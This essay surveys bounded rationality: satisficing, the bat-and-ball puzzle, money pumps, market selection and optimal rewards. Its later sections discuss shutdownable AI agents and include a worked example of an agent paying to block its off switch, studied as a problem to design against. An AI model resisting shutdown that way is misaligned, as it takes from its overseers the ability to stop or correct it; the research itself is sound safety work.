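It was rational for Parfit's robbed man to take a drug that made him act irrationally. Ordinary shortcuts can also be rational to use and still lead to irrational acts. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes a traveller who books a hotel room for a conference by satisficing. She wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the conference, has at least three stars and comes with continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four criteria.

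On the way she rejects an excellent $100 room with a generous rewards programme because it is six miles away. She ends up with a barely acceptable room at the top of her price range. Under her rule, $149 is as good as $1, the rewards programme doesn't count, and a low price can't make up for an extra mile. If someone showed her the two rooms side by side, she would probably switch.

The rule may still be good. Suppose it finds the best room on eight trips out of ten and costs her $40 on each of the other two, an average loss of $8 per trip. If a full comparison takes an hour that she values at $20, the rule leaves her $12 better off per trip on average. But on this trip she has booked a room worth $40 less to her than one she turned down.

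In 1921 the economist Frank Knight accepted the apparent contradiction. He was discussing a boy who picks and eats berries without calculating when to stop, and he wrote that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth. Thorstad thinks a good theory should avoid this paradox and also explain why Knight's remark is tempting.

### The bat and the ball

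A well-known puzzle is a useful test for such theories. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. People seem to go wrong by replacing "$1.00 more than the ball" with "$1.00", which turns the puzzle into simple subtraction.

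Thorstad distinguishes the answer, the reasoning behind it, and metacognition, which is the monitoring and control of one's own reasoning. The monitoring seems to work, since people take longer over the bat-and-ball puzzle, and feel less sure of their answers, than people given a version without the trap. Control is limited because nobody can check every quick thought. Suppose that checking takes 2 points of effort, a mistake takes away 10 points, and quick thinking goes wrong on one problem in ten. Never checking then loses an average of 1 point per problem, compared with 2 for always checking, so it is the better policy even though someone who follows it will sometimes answer "10 cents".

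He concludes that the answer and the reasoning are irrational but the metacognition probably is not. The evidence about the metacognition is suggestive at best. People mostly avoid the mistake when the puzzle has different numbers, so they seem to let few bad shortcuts through. But a person who already feels unsure could check this answer in a few seconds by adding two prices. The puzzle is more useful if we suppose that the policy on checking was rational and ask whether the answer was rational too.

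### Lowering the standard

The philosopher Michael Slote held that an act is right if it is good enough, even when a better one is available. Simon had used satisficing as a way of finding an option, and Slote turned it into a test of whether the choice was right. The idea is attractive for a shopper choosing a bottle of vinegar, who surely doesn't have to spend half an hour finding the best one. It also makes the hotel booking rational, since the room met all the traveller's requirements.

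Slote imagined a woman who sells her home for a satisfactory price although she could get more with no extra delay or risk. By his standard, she does nothing wrong. Thorstad thinks this seems acceptable only because it is hard to believe that a higher price would have no drawbacks. If it had none, she could at least give the extra money to charity. Her case also has nothing to do with limits, because she saves no time or effort by asking for less.

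The lower standard does little to resolve the bat-and-ball puzzle. If "10 cents" is not good enough, then a sensible policy has produced an irrational answer, and Knight's paradox returns. If it is good enough, people have no reason to retract it, yet they often do as soon as they see the mistake.

### Judging the act by the procedure

Most researchers on bounded rationality follow Simon in judging behaviour by the deliberation behind it. If satisficing was an appropriate way to choose a hotel, the booking was procedurally rational, and no paradox arises.

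In Simon's terms, though, the same booking can be substantively irrational. Unlike his salesman, who had no way to find the shortest route, the traveller could have found the better room, but the search wasn't worth the hour.

Applied at every level, this approach has the strange result that "10 cents" is a rational answer to the puzzle, because a rational policy on checking makes the careless reasoning rational, and that reasoning makes the answer rational. Thorstad objects that people should be able to say that someone controlled her thinking well but reasoned badly. A defender of the approach could go up only one level, from the answer to the reasoning, and call the answer irrational because bad reasoning produced it. He would then have to explain why the reasoning determines whether the answer is rational if the policy doesn't determine whether the reasoning is rational.

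The fact that people withdraw their mistakes is less of a problem here. Once someone points out the error, seeing the right answer takes almost no effort, and appropriate deliberation now leads to 5 cents. A person can change her answer without having to say that the earlier one was irrational when she gave it.

### Judging acts and procedures separately

Thorstad calls his own view level separation. He holds bookings and ways of deciding to the same demanding standard, on which each is rational only if no alternative has a higher expected utility. The cost of thinking counts when comparing ways of deciding, but not when comparing rooms. With the figures above, the traveller was right to satisfice, because doing so was better by $12 a trip, but wrong to book the room, because it was $40 worse than the best alternative. In the puzzle, the answer and the reasoning can be irrational even if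 the policy on checking was rational.

On this view, Knight conflated two true statements, that the boy decides rationally and that he sometimes eats the wrong number of berries. Psychologists do something similar when they call heuristics sensible and also list the errors they cause.

The distinction can have practical consequences. Thorstad describes a mother with too many urgent things to think about, such as work, food and the electricity bill. She gives little thought to a loan, borrows more than she can repay, and her family loses its home. Suppose society owes housing only to people who did not lose theirs through their own irrational choices. She gets nothing if she is judged on the loan, which was irrational, but she gets a home if she is judged on how she divided her attention, which was rational. He thinks theorists should study choices about how to divide attention at least as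 much as choices like the loan.

His argument that the loan itself was irrational is weaker. He says her family can blame her for it, and that she would not be blameworthy if she had acted rationally. But anyone who agrees she could not reasonably have given the loan more thought may also think her family shouldn't blame her.

A harder question for level separation is which information determines an act's expected utility. The traveller crossed off the $100 room without weighing its price or its rewards programme. Her booking was a mistake given everything she could have considered, but it may have been the best choice open to her given only what she had noticed.

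### Deciding how to decide

Judging an act by the procedure that produced it can lead to an infinite regress. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement can pick an amount at once or first choose a way of working it out. That choice is another decision, which she could also make well or badly, and choosing how to make it is a further decision. If an act is rational only when a rational procedure produced it, and a procedure is rational only when it was rationally chosen, she has to make an endless series of decisions before she can rationally save anything.

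Jon Elster, a social theorist, proposed that an agent should stop deliberating at some point and take a satisfactory option. But satisficing requires a standard for what counts as satisfactory and an order in which to search the options, and the agent could deliberate about both.

The economist Lipman (1991) gave a mathematical answer in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. Economists often explain imperfect choices by assuming that agents use the best procedure, given the time and effort that thinking takes. Lipman asked why an agent that can't find the best act should be able to find the best procedure.

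In one of his examples, an agent can choose either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. An ideally rational agent would know the answer immediately. A limited agent gives some credence to both answers, although one of them is logically impossible. If its credence that the number is prime is 0.4, the prize has an expected value of $120. If the agent could calculate the answer for $10, it would take the $100 when the number was prime and the prize when it wasn't, for an expected 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 200 − 10 = $150. So it should calculate first. But it may not know whether its calculator can handle 500 digits, and it could buy a book of algorithms before trying, so deciding whether to calculate keeps raising new uncertainties and new options.

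Lipman wrote D₀ for the set of acts, D₁ for the acts together with the procedures for choosing among them, D₂ for the set that also includes ways of choosing those procedures, and so on. He looked for a point where the set stops growing because it already contains every way of resolving every uncertainty about its own members. The sequence D₀, D₁, D₂, … doesn't generally reach such a point, even in the limit, because some procedures draw on calculations from infinitely many levels and so belong to none of the sets in the sequence. A two-step procedure can do this if its first calculation has infinitely many possible results and each result leads to a calculation from a different level.

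He proved that the set stops growing if the sequence continues far enough past all the finite levels, provided that there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how much a single calculation can reveal. The ordinary sequence is enough if each calculation has finitely many results and draws on finitely many kinds of uncertainty, and the number of steps has a finite limit. Once the set is complete, the agent takes the option it perceives as best.

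The economist, not the agent, works through these levels to make sure that the description of the agent's problem leaves nothing out. The theorem therefore counters Savage's suspicion that a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking would end in paradox. It doesn't show that the agent chooses well, since Lipman allows the agent's perceptions to be totally wrong. The agent always does what seems best to it, so it departs from the ideal only in its credences, not in how it acts on them.

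Thorstad calls theories of this kind limit models. Combined with the view that acts inherit their status from procedures, they imply that an act is rational if the best option in the complete problem leads to it. If that option is satisficing, the traveller should book the resulting room and would be irrational to deliberate about whether to satisfice. Thorstad doubts that problems with infinitely many levels have much to do with the problems limited agents face. His objection is weakened because the agent doesn't have to picture all the levels, but the model still assumes that the agent has some view of how good every option is.

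A convergence theorem aims to show that the higher levels make no difference. If every rational way of choosing a method led the saver to put away $5,000, she could save that amount without worrying about the levels above. The conditions for this can be severe. According to Thorstad, *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (Mongin, 2000) found a solution only where the procedure leads to the same act whatever the state of the world. A saver with such a procedure would put away $5,000 even if she had just lost her job. Mongin took the regress as a significant argument that an agent can optimise without being rational.

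Level separation avoids the regress by denying that an act's rationality depends on the procedure that produced it. On this view, the saver has several separate problems, such as how much to save and how to work that out, each with its own best answer. Thorstad suggests that people face only the first few levels, because they can't respond to reasons at the higher ones. Even someone who did face a twelfth level would probably do best not to deliberate there. People also don't need a theory of their own thinking, since they seem to control it largely through feelings, such as a sense that an answer is wrong.

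This reply needs no theorem and is the most convincing of the replies. But it doesn't much help a saver who wants to know when to stop thinking, because knowing that some method is best doesn't tell her which one it is. In Russell and Subramanian's approach, a designer searches for the best method before the agent has to act.

### Which departures are rational

On all of these views, booking the worse room departs from ideal rationality, but the views differ on whether the departure is rational.

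| View | The hotel booking | "10 cents", after a sensible decision not to check |
|---|---|---|
| An act only has to be good enough | rational | rational only if a wrong answer is good enough |
| An act is rational if its procedure was | rational | rational, if the rule applies at every level |
| Acts and procedures have separate standards | irrational | irrational |

On the first two views, the traveller rationally departs from the ideal. If procedures and acts are judged by separate standards, she follows a good procedure, but her act is still irrational. Her use of the rule may not be a departure, because it has the highest expected utility of the ways of deciding available to her. It looks like a departure only when she is compared with an agent whose thinking takes no time or effort.

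Gauthier and Parfit disagreed in the same way about promises. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition, and Parfit denied this. The three views differ over whether the traveller has anything to regret, but this doesn't affect what she should do next time, since all three allow her to go on satisficing.

### Two kinds of ideal

Defending limited agents doesn't require giving up ideals. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad distinguishes two kinds. The first, which he calls a p-ideal, is the most perfect state that beings like us could reach. The philosopher Robert Pasnau starts from such a state and then asks how much of it to expect from people in everyday life. The second kind, a normative standard, gives a test for a belief or a method without describing a perfect state. For example, it might test whether a method is the most reliable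 one available to the agent.

Suppose someone must judge whether a distant tree is a pine or a birch. The p-ideal might be to search through most of what she remembers about trees, since she is able to do so. Relying on a single remembered example would then be as far from this ideal as she could get. But if she has very little time, a standard that weighs accuracy against effort may favour the single example. Her distance from the perfect state is therefore weak evidence about whether she chose a rational method.

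Expected utility can serve as a standard in this sense, as it does when Russell and Subramanian apply it to the programs a machine can run. Thorstad lists being as coherent as possible among the standards a theory of bounded rationality could adopt, so he and Staffel can share a framework while disagreeing about what matters.

A conflict remains for anyone who thinks there is only one kind of rationality. On a weak reading, theories of ideal and bounded rationality answer different questions, one about thinkers without cognitive limits and the other about thinkers with them, so both can be true. On a strong reading, they are rival accounts of the same thing, and the ideal theory is mistaken because it ignores limits, just as it would be wrong to require people to lift a five-ton boulder. Thorstad leans towards the strong reading, which seems hard to reconcile with his verdict that the time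 and effort that thinking takes have no bearing on whether the hotel booking was rational.

Any theory that allows for limits must also say which limits count. The philosopher Jennifer Carr argues that there is no principled reason to ask less of a thinker because of a small memory but not because of overconfidence. Thorstad proposes to allow only for cognitive architecture, the features of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks, such as working memory capacity. The traveller's inability to hold hundreds of rooms in mind at once would then count as a limit, but the habit of reading "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00" would not, because the same mind can do the algebra.

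## Whether exploitation and competition punish departures

The traveller who booked the worse hotel room can accept a $40 loss and use the same rule on her next trip. Some writers think that highly capable agents could not keep doing this. On their view, if every departure from ideal rationality leaves an agent worse off, other agents will learn to exploit it, or rivals who don't depart will outperform the agent and replace it. Departures would then be temporary, and a mature agent would end up close to the ideal.

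### The exploitation argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that an AI system able to improve itself would remove any preferences that others could exploit, and so would come to maximise expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later developed the idea. In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales set the argument out in three premises about AI systems roughly as capable as people:

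- If an agent violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, someone could offer it a series of trades that ends in a sure loss.
- Advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses.
- Knowing that these systems act as if they maximised expected utility would help people predict what they will do.

The first two premises imply that advanced systems will obey the axioms and therefore act as if they maximised expected utility. Bales rejects all three premises, though he thinks weaker versions survive.

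### A buyer who pays to go round in a circle

The first premise is strongest against preferences that form a cycle. Thorstad's car buyer takes the safer car unless the other is at least $1,000 cheaper. Car A costs $19,000, B costs $18,600 and C costs $17,800, and A is the safest and C the least safe, so she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose she has ordered A, and the dealer charges $10 to change an order. She switches to C, which saves her $1,190 after the fee. She then switches to B, which is safer and costs $810 more with the fee, and then to A, which is safer still and costs another $410. She has car A again but is $30 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. If he charged the most she would accept at each step, he could take almost $1,000 per cycle.

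A buyer who knew the dealer's plan would stop at C, because she would see that trading it away leads back to A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore sets a stricter test, in which the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which choices it would face.

A cleverer dealer can pass this test. He offers the buyer car A today for a $10 reservation fee. If she declines, she can take B tomorrow, and if she declines that too, she can choose between C and A the day after, with no fee. She reasons backwards. On the last day she would choose C over A, so tomorrow she would choose B over C, so today her choice is between B and A with the fee. She prefers A even with the fee, so she pays the $10. To get A without the fee, she would have to decline both offers and then take A on the last day, when she would rather have C.

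### Why continuity is different

Nobody has found a money pump of this kind for continuity, the axiom that rules out refusing every risk of a bad outcome, however small. Suppose an agent prefers $1,000 to nothing and nothing to death, but would rather have nothing than accept any chance of death for the $1,000. If it holds a gamble that pays $1,000 but carries a one-in-ten risk of death, it will pay a penny to remove the risk. It will pay the same penny to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk, and would even give up the whole $1,000 to do so. These trades aren't a sure loss, though they may look foolish, because the agent gets the extra safety it paid for.

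Bales doubts that such an agent would be easy to exploit. A swindler might promise it an infinitely valuable outcome in return for £100, but the agent would have to ask whether giving the money to a probable liar was the best way to pursue that outcome. He suggests that proponents of the exploitation argument could drop continuity or treat it as a simplifying assumption. Models without continuity exist, but they place fewer constraints on behaviour and so may support fewer predictions about what an agent will do.

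Some designers would violate continuity on purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a robot that adds the value of obeying a shutdown order to the value of its other work. If both values are finite, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh the order. The proposed solution gives the order absolute priority, so the robot considers its other work only to choose between options that do equally well on obedience. A robot that ranked gambles in the same way would abandon any amount of useful work to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of disobeying. Its owner could lose a lot of valuable work, but this ranking would not give an exploiter a sure profit.

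### What it costs to be unexploitable

The argument for the second premise is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, keep the systems that perform best, and use AI to improve them further. Being exploitable is a form of incompetence, so these efforts should remove it.

Bales replies that some institutions under fierce competitive pressure remain exploitable. Many company boards, for example, decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. Companies keep majority voting anyway, presumably because the risk of exploitation is small or the benefits outweigh it.

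The danger of exploitation is often small because an exploiter, such as the car dealer, has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods in question. People usually take others' money through fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, and obeying the axioms doesn't protect an agent against any of these. A developer who wants to protect a system from loss may do better to teach it finance than to remove the last inconsistency in its preferences.

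Removing inconsistency can also take a lot of computation. An agent that describes the world in detail faces the same combinatorial explosion as Cherniak's belief-checking computer. Acting *as if* it had calculated the expected utilities is no easier in general, because something in the agent must still produce the right choice every time. A coarser description makes the calculation manageable but may leave out facts that matter.

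Bales raises another problem for systems that build their own successors. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and gives its successor a consistent ranking with A above C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, even though the first system considers A worse than C.

He concludes that training and competition will probably push AI systems towards behaviour that approximates the maximisation of expected utility, especially in the situations where they most often meet exploiters. This is a reasonable prediction about the direction of the pressure, but the argument doesn't say how strong it is. (How consistent AI models have become is a matter for measurement.)

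The third premise fails for a simpler reason. Any behaviour maximises expected utility for some choice of utilities, so the theory predicts nothing until we know something about what the agent values. Suppose an agent pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. This is not a money pump if the agent wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, because it got what it wanted each time. Similarly, the car buyer has lost money only if the car A she gets after three trades is worth no more to her than the car A she began with.

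### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection to the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Completeness requires an agent with no preference between two options to be indifferent between them, but he points out that the agent may instead have a gap in its preferences. His test is whether slightly improving one option makes the agent prefer it. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg.

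Preference gaps seem to make an agent vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose the woman owns the egg and swaps it for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg. The dealer then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and $1. She has no preference between the album and an egg that costs her a dollar, so she may accept and end up paying a dollar for an egg she originally owned.

She can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg when she could have kept it for free, she refuses to pay a dollar to get it back and keeps the album. She doesn't have to act against any preference, since she never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

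Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. To require this, the rule would have to forbid some option B because B is worse than A, which the agent turned down earlier, and leave only an option C that is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. So when the agent gave up A, every option it could still get was worse, and an agent that could see ahead would have kept A. The car buyer's preferences aren't transitive, so on the last day the rule would make her take A when she preferred C.

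Thornley's title refers to a widespread belief that mathematicians have proved the exploitation argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents that obey the axioms and doesn't involve exploitation. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain only credences. Money-pump arguments need further assumptions about how the agent chooses, and Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. He also criticises Omohundro's original argument for overlooking completeness and continuity.

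Bales wants to predict how AI systems will behave rather than describe how they decide, and he suspects, without arguing the point, that the money pump for completeness succeeds for that purpose. Other critics say that Thornley's rule makes preferences complete in practice. Once the woman has exchanged the egg for the album and refused to trade back, an observer might conclude that she values the album at least as much. This may describe her behaviour fairly, but her preferences are still incomplete. If she had started with the album, she might have ended up with the egg, so the ranking an observer would attribute to her depends on the order of the offers.

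Philosophers have also objected that it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on the past. By that standard, the woman shouldn't turn down the egg merely because she once had it for free. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that designers need to know only whether an agent can make a plan and keep to it. If it can, money pumps give it no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

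An agent with gaps in her preferences can avoid exploitation and still face other difficulties. Suppose she values both apples and oranges but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. Whatever rate she might settle on, a coin toss for four apples or four oranges has a higher expected value than one apple and one orange, so under the usual theory she prefers the toss. Yet she doesn't prefer either four apples or four oranges to the mixed pair, so whichever she wins, she won't prefer it to what she gave up. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that an agent with incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes must either accept results like this or violate the independence axiom. Neither option exposes the agent to a sure loss, but each means giving up a principle that seems reasonable.

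### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Thornley wants designers to build gaps into AI systems' preferences so that the systems won't resist being shut down. A system with complete preferences could be indifferent between a short run and a long one, but any improvement to the long one would make the system prefer it, and the system might then try to avoid shutdown. He therefore proposes that systems have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that no improvement to a run would make a system prefer it to one of a different length.

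In practice, almost any action leaves some chance of stopping early and some chance of stopping late. Thornley argues that his agents would then maximise expected utility while ignoring their own effect on these chances. Suppose an agent that leaves its off switch alone is equally likely to stop early, having earned $3, or late, having earned $10. Blocking the switch costs $1 but raises the chance of stopping late to 0.9. An agent that maximises expected earnings compares 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = $6.50 with 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = $8.30, and blocks the switch. Thornley's agent adds up the earnings for each length, compares 3 + 10 = 13 with 2 + 9 = 11, and leaves the switch alone. He says its preferences are complete once it is in use, because it can rank all such options. This partly concedes the critics' point about behaviour.

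Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train such preferences. Their agents collected coins in small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents played each grid many times, and coins earned them less reward when they kept choosing the same length of run. The agents couldn't remember their earlier choices, so their best strategy was to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible within it.

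On grids they had never seen, these agents collected about 75% of the coins available for the length they chose. This was 11% or 18% better than agents trained in the ordinary way, depending on the training algorithm. They also scored about 0.75 for choosing evenly between lengths, where 1 is a perfectly even choice between two lengths. A language model that chose between written descriptions of the same kind of situation scored 1.0 and 0.96. The tasks were tiny, and picking from a list of five options is much simpler than running a business with internet access, but the results show that designers can train this unusual pattern of choice and that it carries over to new cases.

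Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent with this pattern can do much worse than an ordinary agent. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. An ordinary agent takes the 4, while an agent that chooses evenly between lengths averages 3. If the second coin is worth 100, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the other averages 51, and the gap has no upper limit. Both agents count as fully useful by Cullen and colleagues' measure, because it compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the length it chose. Thorstad compares this to a man who reasons that he'll be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

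Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose it because an agent that always took the longer run to get the bigger coin would have a preference that could lead it to resist shutdown. Whether the safety is worth the lost work depends partly on how likely other agents are to resist, and Thorstad thinks the evidence that they would is weaker than many people suppose. This dispute does not involve a money pump. If the agent's preferences prove unsustainable, the more likely reason is that its owner could earn more with a different agent.

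### A good bet that ruins most bettors

Competition might remove such agents even if nobody exploited them, much as Alchian and Friedman expected it to remove firms that don't maximise profit. But Alchian wrote that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, as in a race where "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

The effect of competition also depends on what it rewards. Suppose a bettor starts with $100 and can repeatedly stake any part of her money at even odds on an event with a probability of 0.6. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so she maximises her expected wealth by staking everything each time. After ten rounds, her expected wealth is 100 × 1.2¹⁰, or about $619. But she ends with nothing unless she wins all ten rounds, in which case she has $102,400. The probability of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006.

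Another bettor stakes a fifth of his money each time. A win multiplies his wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. Over many rounds he wins about 60% of the time, so his wealth grows by about 2% per round (1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 ≈ 1.02). The table compares four stakes. The last column gives the result of six wins and four losses, the most likely outcome of ten rounds.

| Share of wealth staked | Expected wealth after ten rounds | Wealth after six wins and four losses |
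|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122 | $116 |
| 20% | $148 | $122 |
| 40% | $216 | $98 |
| 100% | $619 | $0 |

Staking a fifth follows the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. It also maximises expected utility for a bettor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Such a bettor maximises 0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f), where f is the share staked, and the maximum is at f = 0.2. Both bettors have correct credences and maximise expected utility, and they differ only in how much they value additional money. In a large population of each kind, nearly all the bettors who staked everything would soon be broke, so maximising expected utility doesn't ensure survival. This doesn't show that the ideal failed them, because by their own utilities a small chance of $102,400 was worth the risk.

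Mistaken beliefs can be profitable in the same game. Suppose a more cautious bettor has a utility of −1/wealth. If she correctly believes that the probability of winning is 0.6, she stakes about 10% of her money, which grows by 1.5% per round. An equally cautious bettor who wrongly believes that the probability is 0.7 stakes about 21%, and his money grows by 2.0% per round. His overconfidence offsets his caution and brings his stake close to the one that maximizes growth.

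### Which traders survive

In these bets the odds are fixed, but in a market the traders' own decisions set the prices. Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied markets of this kind in 1992. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) summarises their finding that the market selects the rule that gives a trader's share of total wealth the highest expected growth rate. If one trader's rule is the best by this measure, she eventually owns all the wealth.

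A trader meets this standard if she saves at least as large a share of her wealth as anyone else and divides her investments in proportion to the true probabilities. Someone with correct beliefs, logarithmic utility and enough patience would do this. But a trader need not be rational to succeed this way, since she could follow the same rule out of habit and do just as well. And a rational trader with a different attitude to risk could choose a slower-growing portfolio and lose everything to someone irrational.

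Later results gave more support to the view that competition punishes departures from rationality. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, showed that if traders are equally patient and at least one has correct beliefs, only traders with correct beliefs survive, whatever their attitudes to risk. These results assume that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on what happens in every possible future, and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

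The results differ because traders in the 1992 model follow given rules for saving and investing, which may or may not be rational. In the later models, every trader maximises expected utility according to her own credences, and chooses how much to save as well as what to buy. A cautious trader with accurate beliefs can therefore make up for a slow-growing portfolio by saving more.

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley 2006) illustrates how wealth moves towards accurate traders. Its model can be applied to the odds above. Two equally rich and equally patient traders with logarithmic utility trade claims on an event that has a probability of 0.6 in each period. One trader has the correct credence and the other has a credence of 0.5. The price of a claim that pays $1 if the event happens is the average of their credences, weighted by wealth, so it starts at $0.55. If the event happens, the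 accurate trader's share of the wealth rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or about 55%. If it doesn't, her share falls to 0.5 × 0.4/0.45, or about 44%.

In the long run, the ratio of her wealth to her rival's grows by about 2% per period, as fast as the wealth of the bettor who staked a fifth. After 100 periods in which the event happens 60 times, she owns about 88% of the wealth, and the price has risen to almost $0.59. Wealth shares in this model change by the same formula as a Bayesian's credences in competing theories. But if no trader has correct beliefs, the market can do no better than the least mistaken trader.

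The argument for other attitudes to risk concerns whole histories of the economy. Over a long enough future, each trader considers nearly every history the others expect practically impossible, so she is willing to sell her claims on those histories to get more in the ones she expects. The trader with correct beliefs ends up holding the claims on the kind of history that actually happens. Nobody needs to try to exploit anyone, and each trader considers the exchange a bargain.

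A trader can have coherent credences and still lose in this way. The trader with credence 0.5 breaks no rule of probability, but he is driven out because he is wrong and never learns. Among comparable traders, however, those who update by Bayes's rule and initially gave some credence to the truth survive at the expense of those who use other rules. This supports part of the ideal, but only when the possibilities the trader considered include the truth.

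### Patience, missing markets and moving targets

Differences in patience can outweigh differences in accuracy. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

survival index = log β − distance of the trader's beliefs from the truth

Here β is the value the trader places on consumption in the next period compared with consumption now. The distance is the average amount by which the logarithm of the true probability of what happens exceeds the logarithm of the trader's credence in it. It is about 0.020 when the credence is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. If the accurate trader has a β of 0.95 and the mistaken trader has a β of 0.98, her index is about −0.051 and his is −0.020 − 0.020, or about −0.040. The accurate trader therefore vanishes, and the price settles at the mistaken trader's $0.50.

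When markets are incomplete, accurate traders can vanish even if everyone is equally patient. Suppose some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational traders may respond by consuming more now and saving less. That is the best choice by their own utilities, but over time their share of the wealth dwindles. (They lose because they save less, whereas the firms with distorted preferences gained because their rivals responded to the distortion.)

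Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, found that traders with accurate beliefs also win in some economies whose resources grow without limit, if the traders' aversion to risk stays within certain bounds. They found that this result doesn't extend much further. Outside these conditions, survival depends on how traders' forecasting errors compare with their attitudes to risk.

Competition between firms is no more reliable at punishing departures. The economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm pays out its earnings once its reserves reach a certain level, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Firms that hold back more money survive longer but are worth less to their owners. In a separate model, Blume and Easley found that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. As capital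 moves between firms, prices change, and the firm that was most profitable at the old prices may not be at the new ones. Bottazzi and Dindo's *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules* (2010) reports a similar effect among investors. If investors' rules take account of prices, the best rule at one price may not be the best at another, so a single rule may never come to dominate the market.

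All the results so far in favour of accurate beliefs assume that the truth is fixed. In many economies, what happens depends partly on what people expect. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, gives an example with two possible events in each period, 0 and 1. One trader always gives event 0 a probability of 0.6, and the other always gives event 1 the same probability. The true probability depends on the average of their beliefs, weighted by their shares of consumption. Whichever event the average favours has a probability of 0.6, and event 0 is favoured in a tie. The trader with the larger share is therefore right.

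If event 0 happens first, the first trader's share rises from 50% to 60%. Another event 0 would raise it to about 69%, but an event 1 would return it to 50%. If the shares continue to move this way as a random walk, the first trader eventually takes over about 73% of the time, and the second trader does otherwise. If event 1 had happened first, the second trader would have been more likely to win, and if he came to dominate the economy, his belief would have been correct there.

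## Whether a limited agent should be given its designer's own goal

A designer can judge an agent by her own goal while giving it a different one to pursue, much as a market rewards traders for the wealth they end up with, whatever they wanted when they invested. A firm's owner does this by paying the manager partly for sales, and gains because rival firms react. Even without rivals, a designer can gain from giving her agent a different goal if it is too limited to pursue hers well.

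Most research on learning agents doesn't address whether an agent should be given its designer's own goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Researchers usually make the reward a direct measure of what they want. A programmer who wants a chess program to win might reward it only for winning, but that reward comes so rarely that the program has little to learn from. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) suggests that it might help to reward the program for capturing the queen too, even though the programmer only wants it to win.

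### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), turned the choice of reward into an optimisation problem. Let U(h) be the designer's score for a history h, which contains everything the agent observes and does in its lifetime. The optimal reward function is

R* = the reward function R that maximises E[U(h)], out of those the designer can choose from.

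Here E[U(h)] is the designer's average score over the histories that could result when this particular agent pursues R. If the designer's own goal is one of the options, the best option scores at least as high as that goal. The formula doesn't give a method for finding the best reward or an estimate of how much it will help.

Singh and colleagues treated evolution as the designer. In one simulation, an agent lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, and its score was the amount of food it ate. Food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 at other times. The agent therefore spent its first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, so it had already learned how to get food by the time any appeared.

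Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked which agents benefit from a goal of their own. They compared limited agents, whose programs come from the set that the designer can afford to run, with unlimited agents, which can run any program at all. An agent of either kind can pursue the designer's goal or whichever reward serves that goal best. Their scores V on the designer's goal rank as follows:

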